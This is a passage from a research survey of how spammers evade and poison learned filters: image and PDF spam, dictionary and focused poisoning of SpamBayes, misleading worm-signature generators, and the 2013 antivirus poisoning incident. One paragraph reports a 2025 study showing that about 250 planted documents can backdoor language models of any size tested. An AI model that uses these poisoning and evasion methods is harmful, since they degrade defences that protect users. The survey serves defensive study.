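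Judging by the same groups, SpamAssassin's developers took roughly two to three years to release rules that caught new kinds of spam. Rules that caught the spam of about 2004 came out in 2007, and rules that caught the spam that grew from 2007 came out in 2009. Blocklists may have stopped much of this spam earlier.

Filters also lost some abilities as developers removed old rules. Release 3.2.0 caught a third of the oldest group, while 3.3.0 caught none of it. In 2010, the share of spam that 3.2.0 matched best began to rise again, and Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had noticed the gap in 3.3.0 and gone back to an old tactic. If so, the spammers behaved like the one in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation. Guerra and colleagues suggest combining old and new filters.

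### Techniques that declined and techniques that spread

Most techniques became less common after SpamAssassin began to detect them, but some became more common. Guerra and colleagues list the ten largest increases and examples of large decreases, including these:

| Technique | First detected by the release of | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid imitation of an Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
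| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending machine gives a numerical address as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Five of the ten techniques with the largest increases concern the greeting in which a sending machine names itself to the receiving server. A spammer can easily stop writing subject lines in capitals, but if he sends through hijacked home computers, their greetings may reveal what they are, and switching to other machines costs money. This fits the finding that headers go out of date more slowly than text. A technique can therefore spread after detection simply because spammers have come to depend on botnets.

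HTML obfuscation is Guerra and colleagues' main example of a technique that spammers abandoned in response to filters. It became common in 2003 and then slowly declined. Like Pu and Webb before them, Guerra and colleagues attribute the decline to filters, because SpamAssassin's rules against HTML obfuscation first appeared in release 3.0.0 in 2004. But the decline began at the end of 2003, at least several months before that release, so the release cannot have started it. Spammers may have been responding to Hotmail and other providers, which were already detecting some HTML tricks by then.

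Spammers' use of illegal characters in the subject line dropped at first after SpamAssassin began to detect them, then increased, and fell again only after 2008. Pu and Webb thought that some condition outside the filter might control the use of this technique, but the counts do not show what that condition might be.

### Whether the rules would have decayed anyway

SpamAssassin's developers write rules for the spam they are currently receiving, so the techniques they target are usually common at the time. If spammers later change their methods for any reason, the rules match less spam. If every technique had a 10% chance of disappearing each month, regardless of filters, about 28% (0.9 to the power of 12) would remain after a year. A set of rules written at the start would lose nearly three-quarters of its matches, even if no spammer had ever looked at the rules.

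Some spam runs last only a week or so. Microsoft's *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006), a post by a member of its anti-spam staff, describes a nine-day flood of messages in September 2004 with the subject line "Dan Rather must be fired!", sent after a scandal involving the American newsreader. According to the post, runs of spam promoting shares usually lasted about a week. A filter rule against the Rather subject line would have caught almost nothing if it had been released a month later.

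To separate the effect of a rule from ordinary turnover, researchers would need a comparison group:

effect of detection = change in techniques with a new rule − change in equally common techniques without one

Guerra and colleagues did not make this comparison, although rules from later releases could have identified techniques that earlier releases did not detect. They found that each release did best on the previous year's spam, but this does not show that spammers were responding to the filter, because the same pattern would occur if they ignored SpamAssassin.

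The fall from 65% to 30% may also reflect a change in how the archive's spam was collected. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) uses the same archive and reports an explanation from its keeper, Bruce Guenter, for a large spike in 2006. One of his spam traps had a wildcard address, which accepts mail for any name at a domain, and it attracted more and more spam, most of it duplicates of other spam he received. Guenter disabled that address after 2006. Guerra and colleagues noticed that the spam of 2006 had peculiarities that soon vanished, and they attributed the change to release 3.2.0. They do not discuss the trap, and some of that spam may have vanished because Guenter had stopped collecting it.

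A better test follows one rule from the day it became public. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) does this for a rule that recognised an unusual format of MIME boundary, the line of characters that separates the parts of an email. The rule matched 17.5% of a large spam collection and no legitimate mail. It appeared in SpamAssassin's public source code on 16 May 2004 and in a finished release in mid-September. (The release was 3.0.0, which Guerra and colleagues date to June, so even the release dates of open-source software need checking.)

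The rule remained about equally effective for the four months before the release, although it should have lost matches from late May if spammers had been reading the source code. It declined somewhat after the release but was still matching a good portion of spam in May 2005, a year after it became public. The post suggests that many spammers used pirated software that they could not update, or that they cared more about getting past the filters of a large provider like AOL. The post uses this rule to show that very successful rules can last, so the rule may not be typical. But at least some spammers took more than a year to respond to a public rule, or never responded.

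### The case that spam hardly changes

In the Anti-Spam Research Group's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), Terry Sullivan disputed the belief that spam is volatile. He described an analysis of roughly 2,500 spam messages from two and a half years, which showed that spam changed, but "*very* slowly". He compared the pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the idea in evolutionary biology that long stable periods alternate with short bursts of change.

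The messages appear to have come from one man's collection. Thomas Juntunen wrote on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list that he had saved all his spam since late 2000, run some 12,000 messages through SpamAssassin and had Sullivan analyse the results. According to Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan used principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few scales that preserve as much of the difference between messages as possible. Two scales preserved 86% of the information in SpamAssassin's test results. The one that stayed constant over the years accounted for 70%, and the one that changed with time accounted for 16%.

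Sullivan measured all the spam with the tests from a single SpamAssassin release. Those tests would have missed any trick the developers had not yet written a rule for, so he probably underestimated the change. A small change, such as swapping one word in "free pills today", can also be enough to get spam past a filter.

If Sullivan is right about the slow pace of change, ordinary turnover less convincingly explains techniques whose use falls sharply soon after detection. Subject lines may last a week, but invalid message numbers and peculiar MIME boundaries come from spammers' software, which they have little reason to replace unless forced to.

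The average spammer and the average filter may also keep pace with each other. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, a non-peer-reviewed undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness stayed about the same over two years in which both spam and the filter changed.

The different speeds make more sense if spammers choose which filters to study. Hotmail's filter protected hundreds of millions of users, so a spammer had a strong reason to test his mail against it and respond within a week. Spam traps and private mailboxes receive mail that spammers send to everyone, and some of those spammers never test their mail at all. Studies of these archives therefore measure how spammers behave on average, and some spammers may adapt much faster.

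### Fifteen years of spam and beyond

Wang and colleagues extended the series from Guenter's archive to 2013, using 5.5 million messages. They did not run successive filters on the messages, so they describe how spam changed but do not measure how spammers responded to a particular defence.

Some changes still look like evasion. Spam contained more and more links over the years, and many of them led to legitimate sites such as Facebook and Google. Spammers were still using this trick, which had been new at Hotmail in 2004. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, an earlier version of the same research, lists the domains that appeared most often in the sender line, which spammers usually forged. In most years a Yahoo or Hotmail domain came first. From 2008 to 2010 it was dyndns.org, which the researchers connect with the traps' own addresses. They think spammers were posing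 as senders from the recipient's own organisation.

Other changes may have little to do with filters. The most common topic was business news until 2004. It then changed more often, moving through topics including software, pornography and medicine before settling on account information. Much of the spam about account information imitated messages from social networks, which by then had millions of members to deceive. The researchers argue that changing topics makes spam harder to filter, but spammers also have to change topics to follow what people will buy or believe.

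Automatic topic analysis can also mislead. The most frequent words for June 2008 included "dass", "kinder" and "angst", which together look like ordinary German, but Wang and colleagues took "dass" to be the name of a defence system for European fighter aircraft.

The archive is also a poor guide to some kinds of spam. Fewer than 5% of its messages contained attached images in any year, even during the wave of image spam in the mid-2000s.

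Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, extended the series to 2016 and tested filters trained on one year's spam against spam from other years. The legitimate mail he used came from employees of Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. A filter trained on Enron mail and 2015 spam can learn to tell an old company's correspondence from recent messages, the kind of mistake Martins da Cruz and Cormack had found. Such a filter could seem to stay accurate for years without learning much about spam.

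All of this spam dates from before spammers could have a chatbot write fluent email for them. Extending the series to machine-written spam involves a further problem, because an archived message carries no reliable record of how its text was produced. A researcher can train a detector to recognise machine-written text and run it on spam from before 2022 to see how often it wrongly flags human writing. The estimate then needs a correction:

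share written by machine = (share flagged − false flag rate) / (detection rate − false flag rate)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the detector flags 30% of current spam, wrongly flags 5% of the old spam and correctly flags 80% of machine-written messages. The estimated share of machine-written messages in current spam is then (30 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 33%. The 80% is the least certain figure, since spammers may use a language model the detector was not trained on, or edit what the model writes. A large share would not show that machine-written spam gets past filters more often than human-written spam. To test that, researchers would need delivery records for both kinds, sent at the same time through similar networks. A spam trap cannot provide those records because it accepts everything.

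## Image spam, 2005 to 2008, and its return

Image spam puts the sales pitch in a picture, so a filter that scores words finds either no text or only harmless text. Guenter's archive contains little image spam, but security companies published frequent counts that show when it rose and fell much more precisely than yearly archives can.

### From one linked picture to millions of different ones

Spammers were already sending pictures in January 2003, when Graham-Cumming made the trick the first entry in his compendium. They usually kept the image on a website and put only a link in the message, according to his *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006). Mail programs such as Mozilla Thunderbird and Outlook Express then began to block linked images by default, so spammers attached the images instead.

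If every recipient gets the same image, a filter can block it by its hash. Spammers therefore made each copy slightly different, for example by adding a few random pixels. The antivirus company Kaspersky saw them test this in 2003 and 2004, but generating a new image for each message took too much computing power for the method to become popular. By mid-2006, spammers could buy software that did it fast enough to send millions of messages an hour, according to a researcher at the security company CipherTrust quoted in Internet News's *Image-based Spam on the Rise* (2006).

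Filters had also begun to use optical character recognition (OCR), which converts a picture of text into text. The tricks spammers used in 2006 targeted OCR, hashes, or both.

| When | What spammers did | How a filter could respond |
|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | Replaced single letters in a message with small images | Read the images with OCR |
| Mid-January | Cut the picture into random rectangles that the mail program reassembled | Reassemble the picture first |
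| About the same time | Drew random lines or dots across the picture | Look for the lines and dots themselves |
| August | Used animation, with frames of noise lasting a fraction of a second around the real message | Read the frame that stays on screen longest |
| By October | Divided the text among transparent frames that added up to the full message | Merge the frames, then read them |

OCR plug-ins for SpamAssassin appeared within a couple of months of January 2006. Some spammers were drawing lines through their text before the plug-ins appeared, so their attacker lag against them would be negative. These spammers may have been responding to a commercial filter, or may have expected the plug-ins because SpamAssassin's users had been discussing OCR since 2002.

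Kaspersky detected the first mailings of animated spam in late August 2006, saw a peak in September and October, and recorded a sharp fall from late November. The trick lasted about three months.

### Why the counts disagree

The best-known figures come from the email security company IronPort, which found images in 1% of spam in June 2005 and 12% in June 2006, according to Internet News. United Press International's *Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam* (2006) gave IronPort's figure for July 2006 as 21%, and iTnews' *No slowing growth of image spam in 2006* gave 33% for January 2007. Graham-Cumming quotes IronPort's figure for June 2006 as 16%, so the number for that month is uncertain.

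Other counts differ far more. Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007) estimated that images made up nearly 52% of spam at the peak in January 2007. In *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (2006), Fumera, Pillai and Roli counted attached images in their own mail and in SpamArchive, a public collection. *Imaged spam* (Hovland, 2006), a mailing-list message about the spam that one hosting company rejected, gave the lowest figure.

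| Where the spam was counted | Period | Share with images |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company (Hovland) | June 2006 | 0.6% |
| CipherTrust (Internet News) | Mid-2006 | 15% |
| SpamArchive (Fumera and colleagues) | January–June 2006 | 17% |
| Researchers' mailboxes (Fumera and colleagues) | April–August 2006 | 25% |
| A large filtering service (Graham-Cumming) | Autumn 2006 | Usually 20–40%, with peaks of 95% |
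| McAfee (iTnews) | End of 2006 | 65% |
| Symantec | January 2007 | Nearly 52% |

Spammers sent images in bursts, so estimates of how common image spam was depend on the day or month measured. Symantec's image spam percentage had "a history of wild fluctuation", according to *Symantec Releases May Spam Report* (2007).

The measured share of image spam also depends on the stage at which a site counts its spam. Suppose a site refuses 90% of its spam without looking at the contents, because a blocklist names the sending machine. If 30% of the remaining spam contains images and a filter stops all the remaining spam, the site will find images in only 3% of the spam it rejects. Something like this may explain Hovland's 0.6%, although he gives too little detail about his system to tell. A count of rejected mail would also leave out any image spam that the filter misses.

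Security companies were selling filters for image spam, so they had a commercial reason to publicise high figures. Around January 2007, their estimates of image spam's share of spam ranged from 33% to 65%. The rise is well supported, since it also appears in the researchers' mailboxes (from 4% in 2004–2005 to 25%) and in SpamArchive (from 9% to 17%).

### Reading the text in the picture

Fumera and colleagues extracted the text from images with commercial OCR software and ran a learned word filter on it. About 60% of the filter's training mail was spam, and the other 40% was legitimate mail from Enron. The results below are for spam with images, with the filter using its largest vocabulary and allowed at most 1% false positives.

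| Text the filter used for messages with images | Missed in the researchers' mail | Missed in SpamArchive |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and body | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| Subject, body and image | 25.3% | 25.0% |
| Image only | 19.0% | 22.9% |

OCR errors did little harm. When the researchers typed out the image text by hand, the filter did about as well as it had with the OCR text, and sometimes slightly worse. Some of the misread words were financial terms that also appear in Enron's legitimate mail, so reading them correctly made the spam look more innocent.

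None of the legitimate messages contained an image, so the experiment could not show how often OCR would cause a filter to block a harmless picture. The spam dated from 2004 and 2005. The researchers wrote that spammers were not yet disguising text inside images, but spammers were doing so by the time the article came out in December 2006.

Members of the same group then tested disguised text in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2007). They replaced the pictures in 1,779 real spam messages with artificial ones. SpamAssassin's OCR plug-in searched the pictures for words on a list and added 3 points to the spam score if it found one. It recognised every undisguised picture. At the strongest level of disguise, which people could still read, it recognised none of the pictures with random colours or with lines cut through the letters. It recognised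 about 66% of those with misaligned letters on a patterned background.

SpamAssassin as a whole did much better. With its learned word filter and internet lookups switched on, it still caught 75% to 90% of the messages whose images the plug-in had missed. On the original messages and 253 others with several images each, it caught 80.8% without OCR and 86.8% with it. The lookups may have inflated these results, because the test took place after the mail arrived, when blocklists had had more time to list the senders. The researchers did not report false positives.

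OCR also used so much computing power that many administrators limited the images their users could receive, according to Virus Bulletin's *High-speed image part recognition*. Fumera and colleagues suggested running OCR only when less demanding tests were inconclusive. They also suggested storing the extracted text so that the filter would not have to process identical images twice, but this saves no computing power once every copy is different.

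### Recognising variations of a known picture

A filter can also ignore the words and look for pictures that resemble known spam. Wang, Josephson and colleagues built such a system at Princeton and described it in *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*. It relies on spam traps, user reports and ordinary filters to catch at least one image from each mailing, then looks for others like it.

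One of its three tests compares colours. The program divides the range of colours into 64 groups and records what share of the picture falls into each. The distance between pictures X and Y is the sum of the differences:

d(X, Y) = |X₁ − Y₁| + |X₂ − Y₂| + … + |X₆₄ − Y₆₄|

Suppose a spam picture is 70% white, 20% blue and 10% red, and a copy with added red dots is 69%, 20% and 11%. The distance between them, which is the sum of the differences in each color's share, is 0.02. A holiday photograph with 10%, 60% and 30% is 1.2 away. The program sets its threshold by measuring the distance from the known spam picture to each of 100,000 legitimate images and taking the smallest. If that is 0.15, it treats any new picture within 0.15 of the spam picture as spam. Of the other two tests, one compares coarse versions of the pictures and the other compares the directions of their edges.

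The researchers tested the system on 1,071 spam images from 178 mailings, collected between December 2006 and February 2007, and on 10 million photographs from Flickr.

| Rule for blocking a picture | Spam images detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| All three tests agree | 63.6% | None |
| A set number of tests agree | 88.9% | 0.00072% (72 photographs) |
| Any one test is enough | 96.1% | 0.17% (about 17,000 photographs) |

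The system took less than 50 milliseconds per image. Its false positive rate may be higher on real mail than in the test, since people also email logos, charts and scanned documents, which look more like spam than Flickr photographs do. Most of the images it missed under the middle rule combined a shifted layout with new fonts, font colours and line colours. A spammer who knew about the system could have made such changes more often.

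Classifiers trained on general features of images, such as the number of colours or the amount of text, can detect spam images without an earlier copy of the picture. Wang and colleagues cite one that caught about 85% of spam images with 15% false positives, and another that caught about 81% with 1%. The second took two to three seconds to process an email with four pictures. In *Learning Fast Classifiers for Image Spam*, Dredze, Gevaryahu and Elias-Bachrach tried to reduce processing time with a simple method for choosing features.

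### Why image spam collapsed

The Princeton and Dredze papers appeared at a conference on 2–3 August 2007, according to *CEAS 2007* (2007) in the dblp bibliography. By then most image spam had gone. Symantec's estimate of its share of all spam fell from nearly 52% in January to 37% in March, 27% in April and 14.5% in June. The share was 8% in July, according to SC Magazine's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down*.

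The number of image messages must have fallen along with their share of spam. For the number to have stayed constant, total spam would have had to grow more than sixfold between January and July. But Postini, Google's filtering service, saw spam peak in October 2007 at about 3.6 times its September 2006 level, according to Google's *1 billion messages not served* (2007).

Security companies credited their filters for the decline in image spam. A vice president of Secure Computing did so in Computerworld's *PDF spam ready to take replace declining image spam*, although his company still put images at about 38% of spam at the start of July. The timing only partly supports this explanation. *Spammers Find New Ways Around Filters* (Patrizio, 2007) described image filters as just reaching the market in late April, when Symantec's figure for image spam had already halved. Some companies had acted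 earlier, but image spam kept growing for about two months after November 2006, when Graham-Cumming judged that filters were coping.

Filters may have made image spam less effective indirectly, by forcing spammers to distort their advertisements. Kaspersky observed that by the end of 2006 the text had become so hard to read that image spam was again "a dead end".

Images also used more bandwidth than text, though this is unlikely to have been the main reason spammers moved away from them. McAfee put image messages at three to four times the size of text messages, and IronPort at more than seven times, so a spammer with limited capacity could send several text messages for each image. But hijacked home computers carried much of this traffic, and PDF messages, which spammers tried next, were also much larger than text, according to Dark Reading's *Spam Changes Direction*.

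PDF spam cannot have started the decline either, because it began in late June and Symantec's figure for images was already down to 16% by May. Text and HTML spam was making up the difference, according to eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*. Spammers had also gone back to linked images, and in April Secure Computing found them using ImageShack, a free hosting site. They no longer had to distort the picture and could even include the logos of well-known stockbrokers. Blocking every link to ImageShack would have caused many false positives, since people used the site to share ordinary pictures.

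The best explanation seems to be that image spam became harder to read because of filters. That would explain why spammers returned to clean pictures as soon as they found a way to deliver them.

### PDF files, spreadsheets and sound

Much of this spam was part of pump-and-dump schemes, in which criminals buy cheap shares, persuade others to buy them, and then sell at the higher price. The recipient only has to remember a company's name, so almost any kind of file can carry the message.

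On 22 July, Liston (2007) wrote in *Recent change in Stock-Spam Tactics (PDF and excel)* that spammers had begun switching to PDF files nearly a month earlier. The first files contained plain text, and later ones contained images, presumably to defeat programs that extract text from PDFs. Tech Monitor reported that Symantec saw 30 million PDF spam messages in June, few compared with the billions of emails it handled each month.

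On 24 July, Bitdefender (2007) announced that PDF spam was declining and suggested that opening a file was too much effort for recipients. Two weeks later, eWeek's *PDF Spam Continues to Spew* (2007) reported nearly 500 million messages in six days from what appeared to be a single share scam. PDF spam peaked in August at nearly 20% of all spam and fell below 1% by the end of the month, according to ITWeb's *Spam on the rise* (2007). It had lasted about two months. Spammers were testing Excel files by late July.

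They turned to MP3 files in October, disguising recordings of a monotonous voice recommending shares as popular songs. MessageLabs, an email security company, intercepted the first on 18 October. In roughly the first 18 hours, MP3 files made up 7% to 10% of unwanted mail, according to iTnews' *MP3 pump-and-dump spam targets inboxes*. Virus Bulletin's *The sound of spam* (2007) reported that MessageLabs counted 15 million that month. Audio spam "never gained much traction" in its first run, according to eWeek's *MP3 Spam Makes a Comeback*, but spammers later tried it again.

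A spammer may drop a format because filters catch it or because nobody opens the files, and the counts look the same in both cases. The lifetimes of these formats therefore don't measure how long defenders took to respond.

### Images and QR codes in phishing mail

Phishers also sent pictures of text, but they could distort them less, because a message that claims to come from a bank has to look genuine. Biggio and colleagues therefore expected OCR to be more useful against phishing than against other image spam.

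Phishing emails have since included QR codes, square patterns that a phone's camera converts into a web address. A filter that checks only text and ordinary links finds no address to look up, and the victim opens the page on a phone, which may be outside the protection of an employer's network. But the phisher cannot distort the code much, because the phone still has to read it, so a filter can decode it with the same kind of software and check the address against a blocklist. To do this, the filter's operator has to spend computing time searching every image and attachment for codes. The phisher also has to persuade the victim to scan the code with a phone, an extra step like the one Bitdefender blamed for the decline of PDF spam.

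## Poisoning the data that filters learn from

Defenders usually respond to evasion by retraining the filter on recent mail. Spammers write much of that mail, so besides altering messages to get past the filter, they can send messages designed to distort what it learns.

Some poisoning attacks make a filter block so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off or keeps searching the spam folder. To do this, the attacker only has to send spam and let the owner label it correctly. Other attacks teach the filter to accept a particular kind of spam, which usually requires some influence over the labels, such as access to a "not spam" button.

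### What one message does to a word's score

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks of the first kind on SpamBayes, one of the free filters that Wittel and Wu had tested with added words. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

raw score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

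It then moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value. The example below uses invented counts for 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages. The neutral value is 0.5 and has the same weight as one message. Each attack message contains both words, and the owner labels it as spam.

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | After 1 attack message | After 10 |
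|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tender | 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| meeting | 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

A single attack message more than doubles the score of "tender" because the filter had seen the word only four times. The score of "meeting" hardly changes. But legitimate mail is full of surnames, product names and other rare words, and one attack message can contain thousands of them.

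### Dictionary attacks and focused attacks

Nelson and colleagues imagine an organisation that regularly retrains one shared filter on everyone's mail. The attacker can write any text but has little control over the headers. Adding a word to an attack message raises that word's score and barely affects the others, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best by including as many words as possible. The researchers call this a dictionary attack.

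One version of the attack used a spelling dictionary of 98,568 English words, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet, a network of discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. The filter had 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, made it misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

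The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, because each attack message was roughly 300 times as long as an ordinary one. With 204 attack messages, the Usenet words outnumbered the words in the original mail by 6.4 to 1, so the attacker had supplied about 86% of the text the filter learned from. An operator could stop this version of the attack by leaving very long messages out of the training data. Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adjust to such checks, but did not test this.

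In a focused attack, the attacker tries to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. He sends spam containing words he expects the message to include, such as the competitor's name and products. The researchers chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and added 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000. (The figure in the article is 16%, but the correct figure is 6%.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With only 100 attack messages and half of the target's words, he succeeded 32% of the time.

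### Two defences and what they cost

The first defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each message before the filter learns from it. The program trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and compares the errors on 50 others. It repeats this with five random samples and discards the new message if it adds too many errors. In a preliminary test, this caught every dictionary attack message and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, each attack message made the small filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam.

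These trials take computing time for every message. The defence also failed against focused attacks, because they target a message that has not yet arrived and may not resemble the test messages. An attacker might also spread his dictionary over many shorter messages, each doing less damage. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied to a suggestion on the SpamBayes mailing list that the defence might be worth implementing, and said he already did something like it intuitively when he trained his filter by hand.

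The second defence adjusts the thresholds. SpamBayes normally treats a message score of up to 0.15 as legitimate and a score above 0.9 as spam, and marks anything in between as "unsure". A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike, so messages may still rank in the right order even when their scores are wrong. The researchers therefore trained a filter on half the mail and used the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter no longer classified any legitimate mail as spam, but even with 1% attack messages it marked almost all spam as "unsure". Users would have had to sort that mail themselves, which is much of what a dictionary attacker wants.

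### Misleading a generator of worm signatures

A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Because worms can spread faster than people can write signatures for them, researchers built programs that write the signatures automatically. One of these programs, Polygraph, collects suspicious network traffic and looks for strings of bytes that distinguish it from normal traffic. A worm can change most of its bytes from copy to copy, but it has to keep the few that exploit the victim's software.

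Polygraph's designers had found that it still worked when 80% of the suspicious traffic was harmless. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that Polygraph tolerated much less harmless traffic when an attacker designed it. In the attack, each copy of the worm also sends the victim one or two fakes, which resemble that copy but lack the essential bytes.

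The fakes mislead Polygraph in two ways. First, Polygraph groups similar samples and favors groups whose shared strings are rare in normal traffic. Each fake shares long random strings with its own worm copy, and these are rarer in normal traffic than the essential bytes that all the worm copies share. Polygraph therefore tends to group each worm copy with its fake instead of with other worm copies, and the resulting signature leaves out the essential bytes. Second, the fakes contain overlapping pieces of a common string, such as "Firefox/0.10.1", which appeared in 12.2% of normal web requests. Polygraph's Bayes signatures add up scores for strings, much as naive Bayes does for words. Each piece gets a modest score, but a normal request from that browser contains all the pieces, so it gets all their scores added together.

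In one test with one fake per worm copy, the best threshold that still caught every worm also blocked 11.74% of normal requests, and any higher threshold missed every worm. Perdisci and colleagues then tried to defeat all three of Polygraph's signature types at once, using two pairs of common strings.

| Signature type | Attacks that succeeded with one fake per worm copy | With two fakes |
|---|---|---|
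| Conjunction (all the strings, in any order) | 65–73% | 89–95% |
| Subsequence (all the strings, in order) | 40–60% | 73–90% |
| Bayes | 90–100% | 100% |
| All three at once | 20–44% | 62–85% |

With one fake per copy, Polygraph still produced at least one useful signature in more than half of the trials. The attack became reliable only with two fakes per copy, when fakes made up two-thirds of the suspicious traffic. The researchers had to write their own version of Polygraph because the original was not public.

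Polygraph's designers replied in *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) that a defender can keep out fakes by checking whether each sample really takes over a program. But they found that a worm could mislead Polygraph even if every sample was genuine. Suppose the worm has 400 unnecessary strings and puts each one into a copy with probability p. A learner that looks for strings common to all its samples will include some of these in the signature, and later copies that lack any of them will escape. After s samples, the expected share of worm copies that escape is

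1 − p^(400 × p^s)

If each copy of the worm has a 99.5% chance of including any given unnecessary string, about 242 of these strings remain in the signature after the learner has seen 100 samples, and 70% of copies escape detection. After 500 samples, about 33 strings remain and 15% of copies escape. The signature eventually recovers, but the worm spreads in the meantime. Newsome and colleagues calculated that a worm might infect 33% of vulnerable computers with this method, when Polygraph could otherwise stop it at 0.5%.

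### Counting poisoned documents

In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that percentages can be a poor guide to how much poison an attacker needs. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and planted documents that trained them to write gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted documents made up about 0.00016% of the text. Adding clean text did not dilute the attack, perhaps because an unusual phrase, like "tender" in the example above, appears in little or no other text that could counteract the planted documents. A defender facing this kind of attack should ask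 how many documents an outsider can plant, whatever share of the total they make up. The experiment covered only a simple kind of sabotage, and the number might differ for more complicated behaviour or much larger models.

### False reports to Gmail

Spammers have tried the second kind of poisoning on Gmail. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam to Google as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them got more spam through.

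He recommends three precautions:

- Limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply.
- Run the new classifier beside the old one on the same traffic and compare their decisions before relying on it.
- Keep a checked collection of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must judge correctly before release.

The first makes poisoning more expensive, as Facebook's limits on user reports do, though spammers can buy accounts and addresses on black markets. The other two should reveal a large change for the worse. They could miss a narrow one because the checked collection may contain nothing like the spam the attacker plans to send, which is also why Reject On Negative Impact missed focused attacks.

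### Clean files that antivirus programs learned to block

The best-documented successful attack in the field used the first kind of poisoning. On 6 March 2013, someone fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of clean files with pieces of antivirus signatures inserted. The next day, Microsoft's antivirus software began to identify a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility as malware. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that this affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours.

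The attacker used Tor, a network that hides a user's address, to send the files to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs and shares them with the companies that make those programs. Several companies' programs flagged the inserted pieces. Microsoft's system classified one of the files as disguised malware and generated a signature from bytes in the clean part, so the signature also matched the genuine program. Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, count about 300 such files by 12 April and about 2,000 files of a second type from 29 April. These were junk files designed to produce the same short checksum as other files, and they nearly caused another false detection.

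Microsoft responded by detecting the altered clean files automatically, using narrower signatures for them and requiring a stronger hash to match. It also stopped rewarding its automated system for detecting planted files. The files had spread widely because companies shared samples, and two reached the test collection of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products.

In August 2015, Reuters reported claims by two anonymous former employees that Kaspersky had secretly tricked rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into blocking clean files. They said the company did this for more than ten years, most often between 2009 and 2013, and that its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly because he felt rivals were copying his software. They declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident.

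Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said an unknown source had attacked it in the same way in 2012. It did acknowledge running a public experiment in 2010 to show that companies copied one another's detections. According to Reuters, Kaspersky told VirusTotal that ten harmless files (20, according to Kaspersky) were malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 companies had flagged them too. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test with similar results, and he doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone.

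The experiments show that one company's false detection could spread through the industry, and Microsoft's account shows that someone exploited this. Neither identifies the attacker, and the case against Kaspersky depends on the claims of the two former employees.

### Why there are so few known cases

Poisoning often isn't worthwhile for a spammer. If he ruins a large provider's filter, every other spammer benefits, but he alone pays for the accounts and the mail. He also has to wait until the provider retrains the filter, whereas a successful disguise gets the next message through. If a test message later gets through, he can't easily tell whether his poisoning or an unrelated change was responsible.

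These reasons apply less to a large group that teaches a filter to accept its own spam, because the group keeps more of the benefit. That fits Bursztein's observation that the attempts on Gmail came from the most advanced groups. The reasons apply least to someone who wants to harm a competitor or cause trouble. Avast's chief operating officer told Reuters that he suspected malware writers who "wanted to have some fun".

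Defenders also have reason to keep quiet, because a published account tells attackers what they noticed. Defenders may miss many cases too, since antivirus programs produce false positives for many reasons and a planted one can look like an ordinary mistake. When Microsoft searched three months of records for signs that someone had already used its software as a weapon, it found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that his company had received waves of doctored files, usually four a year, for about four years until the last one in early 2013.

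Poisoning that makes a filter more lenient is probably even harder to notice. Customers complained when Microsoft blocked their printer software, but a user who finds an extra spam message in his inbox has no reason to suspect that someone tampered with the training data.

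## Phishing sites and their removal, 2007 to 2009

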